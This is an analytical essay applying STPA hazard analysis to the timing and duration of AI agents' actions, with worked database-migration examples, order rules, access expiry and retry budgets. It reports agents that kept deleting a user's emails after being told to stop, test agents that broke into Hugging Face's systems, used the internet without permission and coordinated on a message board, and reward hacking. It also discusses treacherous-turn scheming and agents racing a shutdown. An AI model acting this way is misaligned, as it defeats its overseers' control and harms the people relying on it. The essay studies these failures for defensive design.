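# Unsafe timing and duration in the actions of misaligned AI agents: machine speed, points of no return, rate limits and reversible actions

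## How STPA describes unsafe actions, and where time comes in

An AI agent pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, changing records and sending messages. A misaligned agent's conduct serves aims that its developers or users did not intend, whether or not it hides this. Such an agent can do harm through which actions it takes and also through when it takes them. For example, deleting an old database is routine once someone has tested the new copy, but deleting it before the test can destroy the only good copy of the data.

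Safety engineers use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, to work out in advance how a system could cause harm. STPA treats bad timing as a source of danger in its own right. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set it out in the *STPA Handbook*. Engineers use it in aviation and on autonomous vehicles, and since 2025 several research groups have tried it on AI systems.

STPA treats accidents as failures of control as well as of parts, whereas older methods mostly look for the part that broke. Software is a major reason for this broader view. It does not wear out, and Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that it causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behaviour is unsafe.

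The handbook's example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensitive sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. Those sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this noise, but the software requirements left it out, perhaps because nobody expected the software to be running at that point. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. No part failed, but the software treated the noise as a landing and shut down the engines too soon, 40 metres above the surface.

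### Losses, hazards and the control loop

STPA has four steps. The analysts decide which outcomes they want to prevent, draw the system as a set of control loops, list the commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause each of those commands.

The first step begins with losses, which are outcomes that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage, a leak of private data or a failed mission. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For a nuclear power plant, deaths are a loss and the release of radioactive material is a hazard, because the designers can control whether the material gets out but can't control the wind or move the nearby city. A hazard describes the whole system rather than a component. For example, one hazard is that an aircraft comes too close to other objects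 on the ground, and brake failure is a possible cause. A more specific version of this hazard is that the aircraft doesn't slow down enough on landing. The analysts then restate the hazard as a safety constraint, which is that the aircraft must slow down enough on landing.

In the second step the analysts model control. A controller is whatever makes the decisions, whether a person or a program. It issues control actions, which are commands that change the process it controls, and it receives feedback, which is information about the state of that process. The feedback updates a process model, the controller's internal picture of how things stand. A pilot carries this picture in the head; in software it may be no more than a few stored variables. A control algorithm then turns the picture into the next command. (For human controllers, the algorithm is their procedures, training and experience.)

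An AI agent fits this scheme fairly easily. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) formally models an agent as a policy with a memory. At step $t$, the agent receives an observation $o_t$. The policy $\pi$, running on an underlying AI model, combines the observation with the memory $m_t$ to select an action, $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t)$. A second function, $\mu$, then updates the memory to $m_{t+1} = \mu(m_t, o_t, a_t)$. In STPA's vocabulary, the observation is feedback, the memory holds the process model, the policy is the control algorithm, and the action, usually a tool call, is the control action.

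An agent can be part of two control loops at once. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models a coding agent inside an AI company. The agent controls the codebase by writing code and running commands, while engineers and a safety team control the agent and can terminate it. Leveson and Thomas are firm that a control arrow, such as the one from the engineer down to the agent, shows only that some means of sending the command exists, not that the recipient will obey.

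### Four ways a command can be unsafe

The third step produces the core of the analysis, a list of unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if it leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Failing to give a needed command also counts. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and illustrate them with the unit that controls an airliner's wheel brakes. Its autobrake function applies the brakes automatically when the aircraft lands.

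| Type of unsafe control action | Entry for the autobrake | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving the command leads to a hazard | It does not brake during the landing roll, though the unit is armed | It must brake during the landing roll when the unit is armed |
| Giving the command leads to a hazard | It brakes during a normal take-off | It must not brake during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It starts braking more than a set number of seconds after touchdown | It must start braking within that number of seconds |
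| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops braking on landing before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | It must not stop braking before taxi speed |

The handbook calls these four types provably complete, though they have subtypes: the autobrake can also brake too weakly, or on one side only.

The last two rows, timing and duration, deal with time. In both, braking is the right action. If the autobrake starts late, the aircraft has already used up runway at full speed. If it starts on time but releases the brakes too soon, the aircraft rolls on too fast. The duration category applies only to continuous actions. Switching the brake unit off has no duration, so that cell stays empty. Analysts who rewrite braking as separate start and stop commands will find both faults under timing. The handbook leaves the number of seconds and the taxi speed blank for the engineers of a particular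 aircraft to fill in, and an entry about timing is not much use as a requirement until someone does.

Each entry has five parts. For the late braking, the source is the autobrake; the type is "provides too late"; the control action is the Brake command; the context is the landing, once the set number of seconds after touchdown has passed; and the link is to the hazard of too little deceleration on landing. The analyst has to write down the context that makes a useful command dangerous, because a command that was unsafe in every context would never have made it into the design. Inverting the entry then gives the constraint almost mechanically, as the right-hand column of the table shows.

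Researchers who apply STPA to AI have noted its two time categories but have not yet done much with duration. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, suggest that wrong timing and wrong duration could be particularly hard to overcome because AI systems and their human controllers can work at such different speeds. Carlucci and colleagues list two timing problems for their coding agent: writing code before it has the complete task specification, and continuing to write code after an engineer has cancelled the task. They leave the duration column blank for all seven control actions they examined, including those of the human controllers. But the first hazard they list is an AI system with more permissions than its task requires, which involves duration because a system holds permissions over time.

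### The worst case and the true context

At this stage, STPA analysts keep an entry like braking during take-off, even though most people will object that it would hardly ever happen or that the pilots would catch it. Leveson and Thomas keep the entry whether or not the pilots might switch the unit off in time. They keep it even if the aircraft has an independent backup brake, because the backup may not work or may not suit the situation, and because nobody would deliberately design a brake controller that needs something else to correct it. JASA (2025), a Japanese trade association for embedded systems, similarly advises analysts not to ask whether the event could really occur while they are writing entries, because that question belongs to step four. It allows them to drop an entry that is plainly impossible in practice, provided they record why.

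The drawback of this rule is that it produces a list without probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues don't rank their entries because, they say, the public data could not support the numbers. For agents this drawback seems acceptable, because an agent with aims of its own might wait for the worst conditions, which a faulty brake controller would meet only by chance. The rule also stops analysts from removing an entry because a person will review the agent's work. Human review is a safeguard like any other, and it may come too late.

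The context in each entry must also be the actual state of the world, not what the controller believes it to be. For example, a well-formed entry is that the autobrake brakes during a normal take-off, not that it brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing. The false belief is a cause of the unsafe braking, and there may be others, even if most such accidents would happen that way. Inverting an entry that included the belief would produce a constraint against braking because of that one mistake, and it wouldn't cover braking from any other cause.

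For the same reason, the analysis can leave motives until later. To identify which of an agent's actions are unsafe, and when, an analyst needs to know what the agent can do and what state the system is in.

### An agent that moves a database

Suppose a company has an agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent can take five discrete actions. In the proper order, it backs up the old records, copies them to the new database, verifies the copy, switches the company's live traffic to the new database, and deletes the old records. It also holds administrator access while it works, which is a continuous action that can last too long or end too soon. The task is ordinary, but Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, name overwriting critical records among the risks of using agents with tools in companies.

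The agent is the controller, and the two databases and the traffic are the process it controls. Its feedback is whatever the tools return: row counts, error messages, the result of the verification. Its process model is its running record of which steps are complete. The company wants to avoid losing customer data for good, cutting customers off from its service, and exposing their data to outsiders. Three hazards matter most:

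- H-1: The company has no complete and correct copy of its customer records.
- H-2: Live traffic goes to a database with missing or wrong records.
- H-3: The agent holds access that its current task does not require.

An entry in the timing category is then "the agent deletes the old records too early, before the new copy has passed verification [H-1]." The constraint is that the agent must not delete the old records until the new copy has passed. Under the worst-case rule, the entry stays even if a backup exists, because the backup could be incomplete or stored on the same machine.

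### Where misalignment enters

In the fourth step, the analysts take each entry and work backwards to what could cause it. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller issues an unsafe command, any of which could lead to the early deletion. The controller may fail, for example, if the agent crashes, restarts and resumes at the wrong step. It may receive an unsafe command from above, such as a hurried engineer's instruction to delete. Its process model may be wrong because the verification tool checked only a sample of the records, or because the success message belonged to an earlier copy. Lists of such causes regularly include delayed feedback, and Thomas (2017) includes it in the diagram of causes in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*. Finally, the control algorithm, which turns the process model into a command, may be faulty.

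Misalignment belongs in the control algorithm, because the agent may delete the records even when its information about the databases is accurate. The cause need not be sinister. Carlucci and colleagues generated about 250 loss scenarios and grouped them into about thirty patterns. In one pattern, the controller's learned policy prioritizes finishing the task or starting it quickly over obeying stop signals or waiting for complete information. Such an agent deletes early because deletion is the last item on its list. Another agent might delete early to hide traces of its past actions in the old records. The entry and the constraint are the same for both agents.

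Barrett and colleagues treat the human as the controller and the AI as part of the controlled process, so they instead place misalignment in the human's process model, as an error. The operator assumes the system has the intended goals, but it complies with commands only if they do not interfere with its own goals. The two placements are compatible, because the same agent can have a faulty control algorithm in the loop where it commands the databases and be misunderstood in the loop where people command it.

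The right remedy still depends heavily on the cause. If the agent deleted the records because of a stale success message, engineers can repair the message. But better feedback won't restrain an agent that already knew the copy was unverified, and may help it choose when to act. If software outside the agent enforces a constraint, the constraint can work without engineers knowing the cause. Doshi and colleagues propose turning STPA's results into rules on the order of tool calls, and checking each call against them before it runs. For an agent that manages a calendar, one of their rules is that after every change to an event, an email must go to each attendee. They have tested the approach in a formal model but not yet on a working agent. Without rules, the model checker quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, though it searched only sequences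 of limited length. The corresponding rule for the database is that no deletion may run before a successful verification. This would block both an eager agent and a deceitful one, as long as neither can tamper with the check or fake the verification.

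## Acting too early, too late or in the wrong order

If an agent deletes a database too early, deleting it later would have been fine. A rule against this fault has to specify when deletion becomes acceptable, which the phrase "too early" doesn't do. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, dealt with this problem while giving STPA a mathematical form.

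Thomas writes a hazardous command as $(SC, T, CA, Co)$, the source controller, type, control action and context found in every STPA entry. The type can only be "provided" or "not provided", so timing goes into the context, a list of variables and their values such as "train motion: stopped". For example, instead of saying that a robotic arm captures a space vehicle too early, Thomas says that it captures the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on. Similarly, a pilot who overtakes another aircraft too late after receiving clearance is described as overtaking after the clearance has expired. Engineers can build a controller that checks whether the thrusters are on, which is more useful to them than an instruction not to capture the vehicle too early.

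### Windows, deadlines and order rules

Let $x(t)$ be the state of the system at time $t$, and let $S_a$ be the set of states in which action $a$ is safe. A command to do $a$ at time $t$ is safe if $x(t)$ is in $S_a$, and the times when this holds form the action's window. The command is too early if $x(t)$ is outside $S_a$ but would have entered it had the controller waited. It is too late if $x(t)$ is outside $S_a$ but was inside it before.

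A command can be too early and too late at once. A train that opens its doors between two stations opens them too late for one platform and too early for the next. Thomas (2012) lists opening the doors before the train has stopped or after it has started moving as a timing fault, then notes that this is the same as opening them while the train is in motion. Whether a command is labelled early or late matters less than the state of the system when the command is carried out.

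An order rule, written $a \prec b$, requires a successful $a$ before every $b$. It becomes an ordinary condition on the state once the state includes a record of past actions and their results. For example, "verify before deleting" then means that the agent may delete only when the record contains a successful verification.

Some late commands are harder to express this way. Thomas's table for the train doors includes a stopped train with an emergency on board. The doors should open in that context, and opening them late is hazardous. But the context is the same after two minutes as after two seconds, so the analyst has to add elapsed time to it or write a separate deadline. Logically, a late command is one that the controller withheld for a while and then gave, so Thomas could have left out the columns for "too early" and "too late". The thesis keeps them because analysts who had to fill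 them in often found more causes of accidents.

A controller can follow such a rule only if it can tell whether the condition holds, so Thomas requires the controller's process model to contain every variable in the context. An agent that never receives a verification result can't tell whether it may delete. It also may not know how long it has waited if its tools return no timestamps.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

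Carlucci and colleagues did this exercise for their coding agent in June 2026. They had no inside access to a company, so they based their description of a generic AI developer on public documents, such as safety frameworks and risk reports. They assumed that the developer already monitored its agents, restricted what they could run and had people review the agents' code. They defined six losses and eight hazards, including one about the agent's speed, and checked seven control actions against STPA's four types.

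| Controller | Control action | Timing entries |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Kill the agent | Too late, after it has refused several commands; too early, before it is clearly unresponsive |
| Engineer | Send chat commands | Too late, after it has finished the task badly; too early, before it has finished processing |
| Engineer | Change permissions | Too late, after it has completed the task |
| Safety team | Kill the agent | Too late, after it has produced harmful outputs |
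| Safety team | Replace its output with a trusted model's | None |
| Agent | Write code | Before it has the complete task specification; after a cancellation or stop command |
| Agent | Execute shell commands | None |

Six of the eight timing entries are about people who intervene at the wrong moment. Only two are about the agent, and both concern writing code. (The table above omits their empty duration column.)

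The missing entry for shell commands is a serious gap, because a coding agent can use these typed instructions to the operating system to delete files, change databases and put new software into service. A reviewer can check code before it runs, but a deletion takes effect at once. Carlucci and colleagues list shell commands that exceed the scope of the task, but a deletion can be within scope and still premature. They say that their analysis covers only some of the unsafe control actions, so the cell is probably blank because the work is unfinished, not because they found the timing of shell commands harmless. They also have not confirmed that any of their hazards occur in practice, which would require a company's own data.

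### How agents mistime their actions

An agent may act before its instructions or feedback are complete. Suppose an engineer asks it to clean up a table of customers and then explains in a second message which rows to keep. An agent that starts after the first message may delete the wrong rows. An agent may also act too early on feedback, for example by treating a copying job as finished when the tool has only reported that it started. Carlucci and colleagues attribute premature coding to an agent's tendency to rush to finish, signals that arrive late, and partial signals that the agent misreads.

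A check can also become outdated before the agent acts on it. If the agent verifies the new database at noon and deletes the old one at five, it has followed the rule to verify before deleting, but any changes customers made in the old one that afternoon are lost. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The rule can prevent it by also limiting the time between the check and the action. If $t_a$ is the time of the check and $t_b$ the time of the action that relies on it, the rule becomes $0 < t_b - t_a \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is how long the check stays valid. The company could instead forbid changes to the records between the check and the action.

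With cancellation, a person decides when the window closes. A line of code that was fine to run a second earlier may be a violation once the engineer cancels the task. Obeying the cancellation can conflict with other rules. Suppose the engineer cancels while the agent is halfway through switching customers to the new database. Issuing more commands would disobey the cancellation, but stopping would leave customers split between two databases. One of Carlucci and colleagues' patterns describes a similar accident, in which someone interrupts an operation after its destructive phase and before its constructive one.

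Thomas has a formal test for such conflicts. Let $HP(H, SC, CA, Co)$ be true if hazard $H$ results when controller $SC$ gives command $CA$ in context $Co$, and let $HNP$ be true if the hazard results when the controller doesn't give it. A sound design must then satisfy

$$HP(H_1, SC, CA, Co) \Rightarrow \neg HNP(H_2, SC, CA, Co)$$

for every pair of hazards $H_1$ and $H_2$. If giving a command is hazardous in some context, withholding it in that context must not be. Where the test fails, the controller has no safe choice, and Thomas says that the best solutions usually involve changing the design. In this case the engineers could build a switch that either completes or has no effect at all.

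### Four safe orders out of 120

The faults that destroy something before its replacement is ready are mostly faults of order, and the database move shows how easily they slip through. Assume that the agent carries out each of its five steps once, and that nobody changes the records during the move. The steps can come in $5! = 120$ orders. The rules are:

$$\text{copy} \prec \text{verify} \prec \text{switch} \prec \text{delete} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{back up} \prec \text{delete}$$

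The first rule puts four of the steps in a fixed sequence. The backup can then go in any of five places, before, between or after them, but the last place comes after the deletion and breaks the second rule. Four safe orders remain:

- back up, copy, verify, switch, delete
- copy, back up, verify, switch, delete
- copy, verify, back up, switch, delete
- copy, verify, switch, back up, delete

The other 116 orders vary in how much harm they do. In 40 of them, the agent deletes the records before backing them up or copying them, so the data are lost. (Deletion comes first among those three steps in a third of all orders.) In many of the rest, the outcome depends on luck. If the agent switches the traffic before it verifies the copy, customers end up on an unchecked database, which does no harm if the copy is good. A company could run the move in that order for years before noticing a problem.

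A filter that checks each command against a list of permitted commands, without regard to what came before, can't allow the four safe orders and block the other 116. It gives the same answer wherever a command appears in the sequence. The agent needs all five commands, so all five are on the list, and the filter allows all 120 orders. Removing any command from the list would stop the agent from finishing the job. The agent's chance of success isn't 4 in 120, because no competent agent would pick an order at random.

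A person who approves commands one by one has the same problem if the screen shows only the command. A request to delete the old customer table looks fine because the deletion is part of the plan. To judge it, the person needs to know whether the verification passed, when it ran and what it covered. Doshi and colleagues add that people who get too many of these requests stop paying attention to them. They argue that the risk comes less from single tool calls than from how calls combine. They cite an incident on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in which malicious instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Coding agents routinely read files and publish changes.

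The check must therefore record which steps have already happened. For the database, it has to enforce only four conditions: verification requires a finished copy, the switch requires a successful verification, and deletion requires both the switch and the backup. Doshi and colleagues propose a more general scheme that sorts sequences of calls into those that software should block, those that must happen, those that may run freely and those that a user must confirm.

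Blocking works better against actions taken too early than against those taken too late. Software that intercepts an agent's calls can hold back a premature deletion, but it can't make the agent send an overdue email. After the calendar agent changes an event, the software could enforce Doshi and colleagues' rule by refusing all other calls until the agent has emailed the attendees. But if the agent stops without sending the email, the attendees won't know that their meeting has moved, and another program or a person will have to tell them.

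### An agent that didn't stop

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting emails after its user had told it to wait. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps. The user, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, had asked it to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced.

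According to the screenshot Willison describes, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept running commands, one of them with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent, in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, that it stopped only when she killed all the processes on that machine.

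Accounts of the damage differ. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to delete emails. Yue's own messages describe the agent as deleting emails, so it probably did delete some, but the figure of hundreds is less certain.

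The agent made two timing errors. It deleted emails before getting the required approval, and it carried on after Yue had cancelled the task. Yue attributes the first error to compaction, in which the agent condenses its history when a long session fills the space that the underlying model can read at once. The method had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait, which existed only in its memory. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find.

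Carlucci and colleagues link code written after a stop command to three of their patterns: excessive trust based on past performance, misunderstanding the task's scope, and eagerness to finish. None of their patterns covers a controller that forgets an earlier instruction, and this case may be a reason to add one that does.

It is less clear why the stop messages failed. The agent may have read them and carried on, or it may not have got to them while it worked through its commands. In either case, killing the agent's processes, unlike messaging it, didn't depend on its cooperation. There is no sign that the agent had a hidden aim. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reported that Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake". The agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but unless something outside the agent enforces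 that promise, compaction could remove it as easily as the original instruction.

### Waiting on purpose

An agent with its own aims could also choose when to act. One of the patterns Carlucci and colleagues list is an agent that detects that someone is about to terminate it and acts quickly before the shutdown completes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI that waits much longer, in a scenario he called the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and it cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and pursues its own goals. People would correct or shut down an AI that revealed such goals early, so it waits until they can no longer intervene.

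Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. Instead of trying to survive, an AI might break down in a way that reassures its engineers, so that they place more trust in a successor with similar goals. There might also be no deception at the start. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy could be helpful and charming for years, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would serve that goal better. Tests in those early years would find no hidden plan because the AI didn't have one. The Alignment Forum's page on the *Treacherous Turn* adds that a weak agent may cooperate because trade serves it well, then stop once it can take what it wants by force.

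Order rules only partly protect against an agent like this. In the database move, it could follow one of the four safe orders and still delay the deletion until the company has discarded its backup. To prevent that, the condition for deleting has to cover the overseers' situation as well as the agent's progress. For example, it could require that a usable backup still exists and that someone is on duty to restore it.

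The main objection to the treacherous turn is about evidence. Critics of Bostrom's wider argument suggest testing an AI in a sealed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a hostile AI would behave well there too. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares this reply with a move in the debate about God and evil. When critics argue that some suffering seems pointless and so probably is, sceptical theists answer that humans know too little to draw that conclusion. Bostrom similarly denies that we can infer that an AI is benevolent because it seems so. Danaher doubts that any amount of good behaviour would satisfy Bostrom, and argues that this either makes Bostrom's position absurd or gives people a further reason to share his alarm. Danaher has some sympathy with worries about AI risk, and mainly wants clearer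 standards for claims about what a superintelligence could do.

This is a good objection to the claim that tests are worthless, but it has less force against a claim only about timing. Good behaviour while people can intervene is evidence of how the AI behaves under that condition. To learn what it does when people can't intervene, testers have to put it in situations where it has reason to believe that nobody could stop it. This is difficult if the AI suspects a test, but better tests could still provide evidence.

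Other critics doubt that an AI would get as far as waiting to act. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, expects a "sordid stumble", in which a system with bad values reveals them before it is any good at hiding them. The dispute is largely about how long a system would remain bad at hiding its values and how obvious the signs would be. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton thinks a model is very unlikely to become deceptive if it understands the goal its trainers intend before it develops long-term goals of its own, and expects training to produce these traits in that order.

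There is little direct evidence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments using deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. A signal or a second agent stood in for the human observer, and the rewards favoured a turn. No turn arose on its own, but the researchers could easily plant the behaviour by tampering with the training data or by having the agent imitate examples of it.

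The failure to produce a turn naturally is weak evidence about today's agents, which run on far more capable models than these small learners. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that current systems can already do what a turn requires, which is to deceive, understand their own situation and plan strategically. Neither work reports a system that combined these abilities by itself, waited and then turned. It is an open question whether ordinary training would produce such an agent. There is better evidence that someone could plant the behaviour deliberately, which gives a company reason to guard against a well-timed betrayal even if it finds Wheaton's argument convincing.

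## Continuing too long or stopping too soon

STPA's duration category covers only continuous actions, and it isn't obvious that an AI agent performs any. The agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails issued each deletion as a separate command, and each took only a moment. An analyst could list every deletion after the first stop message as a command given too late, but it is more natural to say that the agent went on for too long, which is a fault of duration.

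### What lasts when every command is brief

Leveson and Thomas split the autobrake's braking into a start command and a stop command. The analysis loses nothing, because releasing the brakes too soon is recorded as giving the stop command too early. Similarly, if a crew switches off the brake unit, the danger that it stays off too long is recorded under the Power On command, as giving that command too late or never.

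An agent's tool calls mostly resemble these separate commands, since the agent sends a command, gets a result and chooses again. The duration column could then be left empty without losing anything, as it is in the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, but only if the analyst has listed the command that ends each lasting process or condition. Their list includes killing the agent and changing its permissions, so it covers the case of an engineer who withdraws access too late. It has no separate command for ending a background process or releasing a lock on shared records, so faults in those commands can't appear in any column.

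Some of these faults reappear in their loss scenarios. An agent keeps using a stored credential after an engineer has withdrawn the permission behind it. A process the agent started keeps running after someone kills the agent. A killed agent never releases its lock, so other programs can't use the locked resource. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to recheck every cell they marked as not applicable. When the system is an agent, a list of things that persist, such as credentials, processes and locks, makes that check easier.

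| What lasts | What ends it | If it lasts too long | If it ends too soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | Expiry or revocation | The agent can change systems it no longer works on | A step fails halfway |
| Background process | Its own exit or a kill command | It keeps acting after the agent has stopped | A copy or backup is incomplete |
| Lock on shared records | A release command | Other programs can't use the records | Someone changes the records during the copy |
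| Repeated attempts | Success, a limit or giving up | The agent turns to methods nobody approved | It abandons a task it could have done |
| The task itself | A result, a cancellation or a handover | The agent does work that nobody wants any more | It reports success on unfinished work |

Controllers often continue too long because they get no signal to stop. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft pitches down slightly as it comes to a stop. The simulator's software didn't show this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. An agent has the same difficulty if its tools never report that a job has finished or can't be done.

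### Access that outlasts the task

Suppose the company in the database example can give its agent administrator access for either 15 minutes or 30 days (43,200 minutes). The longer grant lasts 2,880 times as long, and the difference in unneeded access can be even larger. If the work takes 10 minutes, the agent keeps access it doesn't need for 5 minutes under the short grant and 43,190 minutes under the long one, which is more than 8,600 times as long.

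Harm doesn't necessarily grow in proportion to the length of an access grant, because an agent can delete a database in the first second of a short grant or a long one. A short grant mainly removes later opportunities. For example, the agent can't wait three weeks for the company to discard its backup, and an outsider who finds the expired credential in an old log can't use it.

Expiry also protects the company when someone forgets to revoke access, because the access ends by itself. Carlucci and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the company should keep permissions to the minimum needed throughout the task and revoke any excess before the agent can use it. Unlike expiry, that standard depends on the company noticing the excess in time. Expiry also limits the damage from stored credentials, as long as the systems that accept them check the expiry date.

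A four-hour job would need sixteen 15-minute grants of access. If software renews access whenever the agent asks, expiry removes access from agents that have finished but doesn't restrain one that keeps going. To restrain it, the software must renew access only if the task is still open and the current step still needs the access. Short grants can also stop an agent too soon, because access may run out in the middle of a step. Before starting a step that can't safely stop halfway, the software should check that the remaining time exceeds the longest the step could take.

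Background processes need their own limits. Yue stopped the email agent by killing all the processes on one computer, but a company's agent may have started jobs on many servers. Engineers can give each job a time limit when it starts, or tie it to the agent's session so that it ends when the session does.

### Agents that rarely gave up

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and were looking for the solutions to their tasks. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident, with times in UTC.

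| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again, at 00:06 |
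| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | An alert comes at 12:03; responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and blocks new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the main model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
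| 29 July | Staff shut down a further version from the same family |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the start of this activity to May, but OpenAI's list of events starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote an unexpected file to an internal service.

Both the agents and the evaluations continued too long. The intrusion came more than six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. On 19 July, responders took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

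It is less certain that stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI's evaluations did stop briefly in early July, but after they resumed, the agents were back on the internet by just after midnight on 8 July. Responders had repaired the weakness they knew about, but the leaders of the response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. The pause ended too soon. It would have been better to resume only after responders had explained what the agents had been doing, as well as repaired the service.

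Stopping the agents also took more than one command. An administrator account that an agent created on 19 July lasted until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after responders began stopping the runs. The version that staff shut down on 29 July had lasted six days past the reported shutdown of its family. Leveson and Thomas identify a common flaw in controllers that may apply here. The controller assumes that earlier commands have worked, especially when no feedback confirms it.

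OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert about it and can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the run continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs and messages from other agents. Its models rarely gave up on any task. Despite many attempts, no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. These figures don't fully separate difficulty from time, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer. Training also contributed, because models had sometimes earned rewards for using parts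 of their environment that were meant to be off limits.

### A budget and a way to give up

A company can limit how many attempts an agent makes, how long it works or how much it spends. Such a budget makes sense because each failure is evidence that the task is impossible. Let $u$ be the share of tasks that are impossible, and $s$ the chance that an attempt solves a task that is possible. If attempts are independent, the probability that a task is impossible after $n$ failures is

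$$P(\text{impossible} \mid n \text{ failures}) = \frac{u}{u + (1-u)(1-s)^n}$$

Suppose that all 198 unsolved tasks are impossible, so that $u$ is about 0.22, and that $s$ is one half. The probability that a task is impossible then rises from 22% at the start to 69% after three failures and 90% after five. An agent that stopped after five attempts would still solve about 97% of the possible tasks. With real tasks the probability would rise more slowly, because the possible tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be the hardest.

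An agent that reaches its limit also needs an acceptable next step. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that an agent with an impossible task needs an authorised way to end it, such as abstaining, reporting that it is blocked, asking for help or terminating. On this view, whether an agent persists should depend on whether it is making progress, whether it has authority for what it is doing and how risky that action is.

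How tasks are scored affects whether an agent will use this way out. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure earns 0 and an honest report of being blocked earns $b$. An agent that maximizes its score will continue as long as its chance of success exceeds $b$. If $b$ is 0, the agent continues while it has any chance of success. If $b$ is 0.1, it gives up once its chance falls below 10%.

This only works if an agent expects less reward from cheating than from giving up. An agent that expects to steal an answer half the time will ignore a reward of 0.1 for giving up, so someone has to detect cheating and the scoring has to penalize it. If $b$ is too high, agents will abandon difficult tasks they could have solved. An agent with aims of its own might also claim to be blocked on work it would rather avoid, so its overseers would need to check some of those claims. Companies can reduce the problem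 by removing impossible tasks beforehand. Anthropic has added checks that tasks are solvable, according to Raftari.

### Models that stopped by themselves

Raftari also describes tests in which models stopped on their own. In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations run by the company Irregular. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but only after gaining access. In separate incidents at Anthropic, an internal research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Another Anthropic model encountered real infrastructure but took the evidence of this to be part of the exercise.

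The evidence for the Google cases comes from the company's statements to journalists, and Google has published no technical report on them. Even if the statements are accurate, the models stopped too late to prevent unauthorised access. A model may have to interact with a system to find out whether it is real, and that interaction can be the violation. Raftari therefore wants software to verify the target before the agent logs in. The cases still show that an agent can abandon a goal partway through. Testers could measure how often agents do this and how far they get first.

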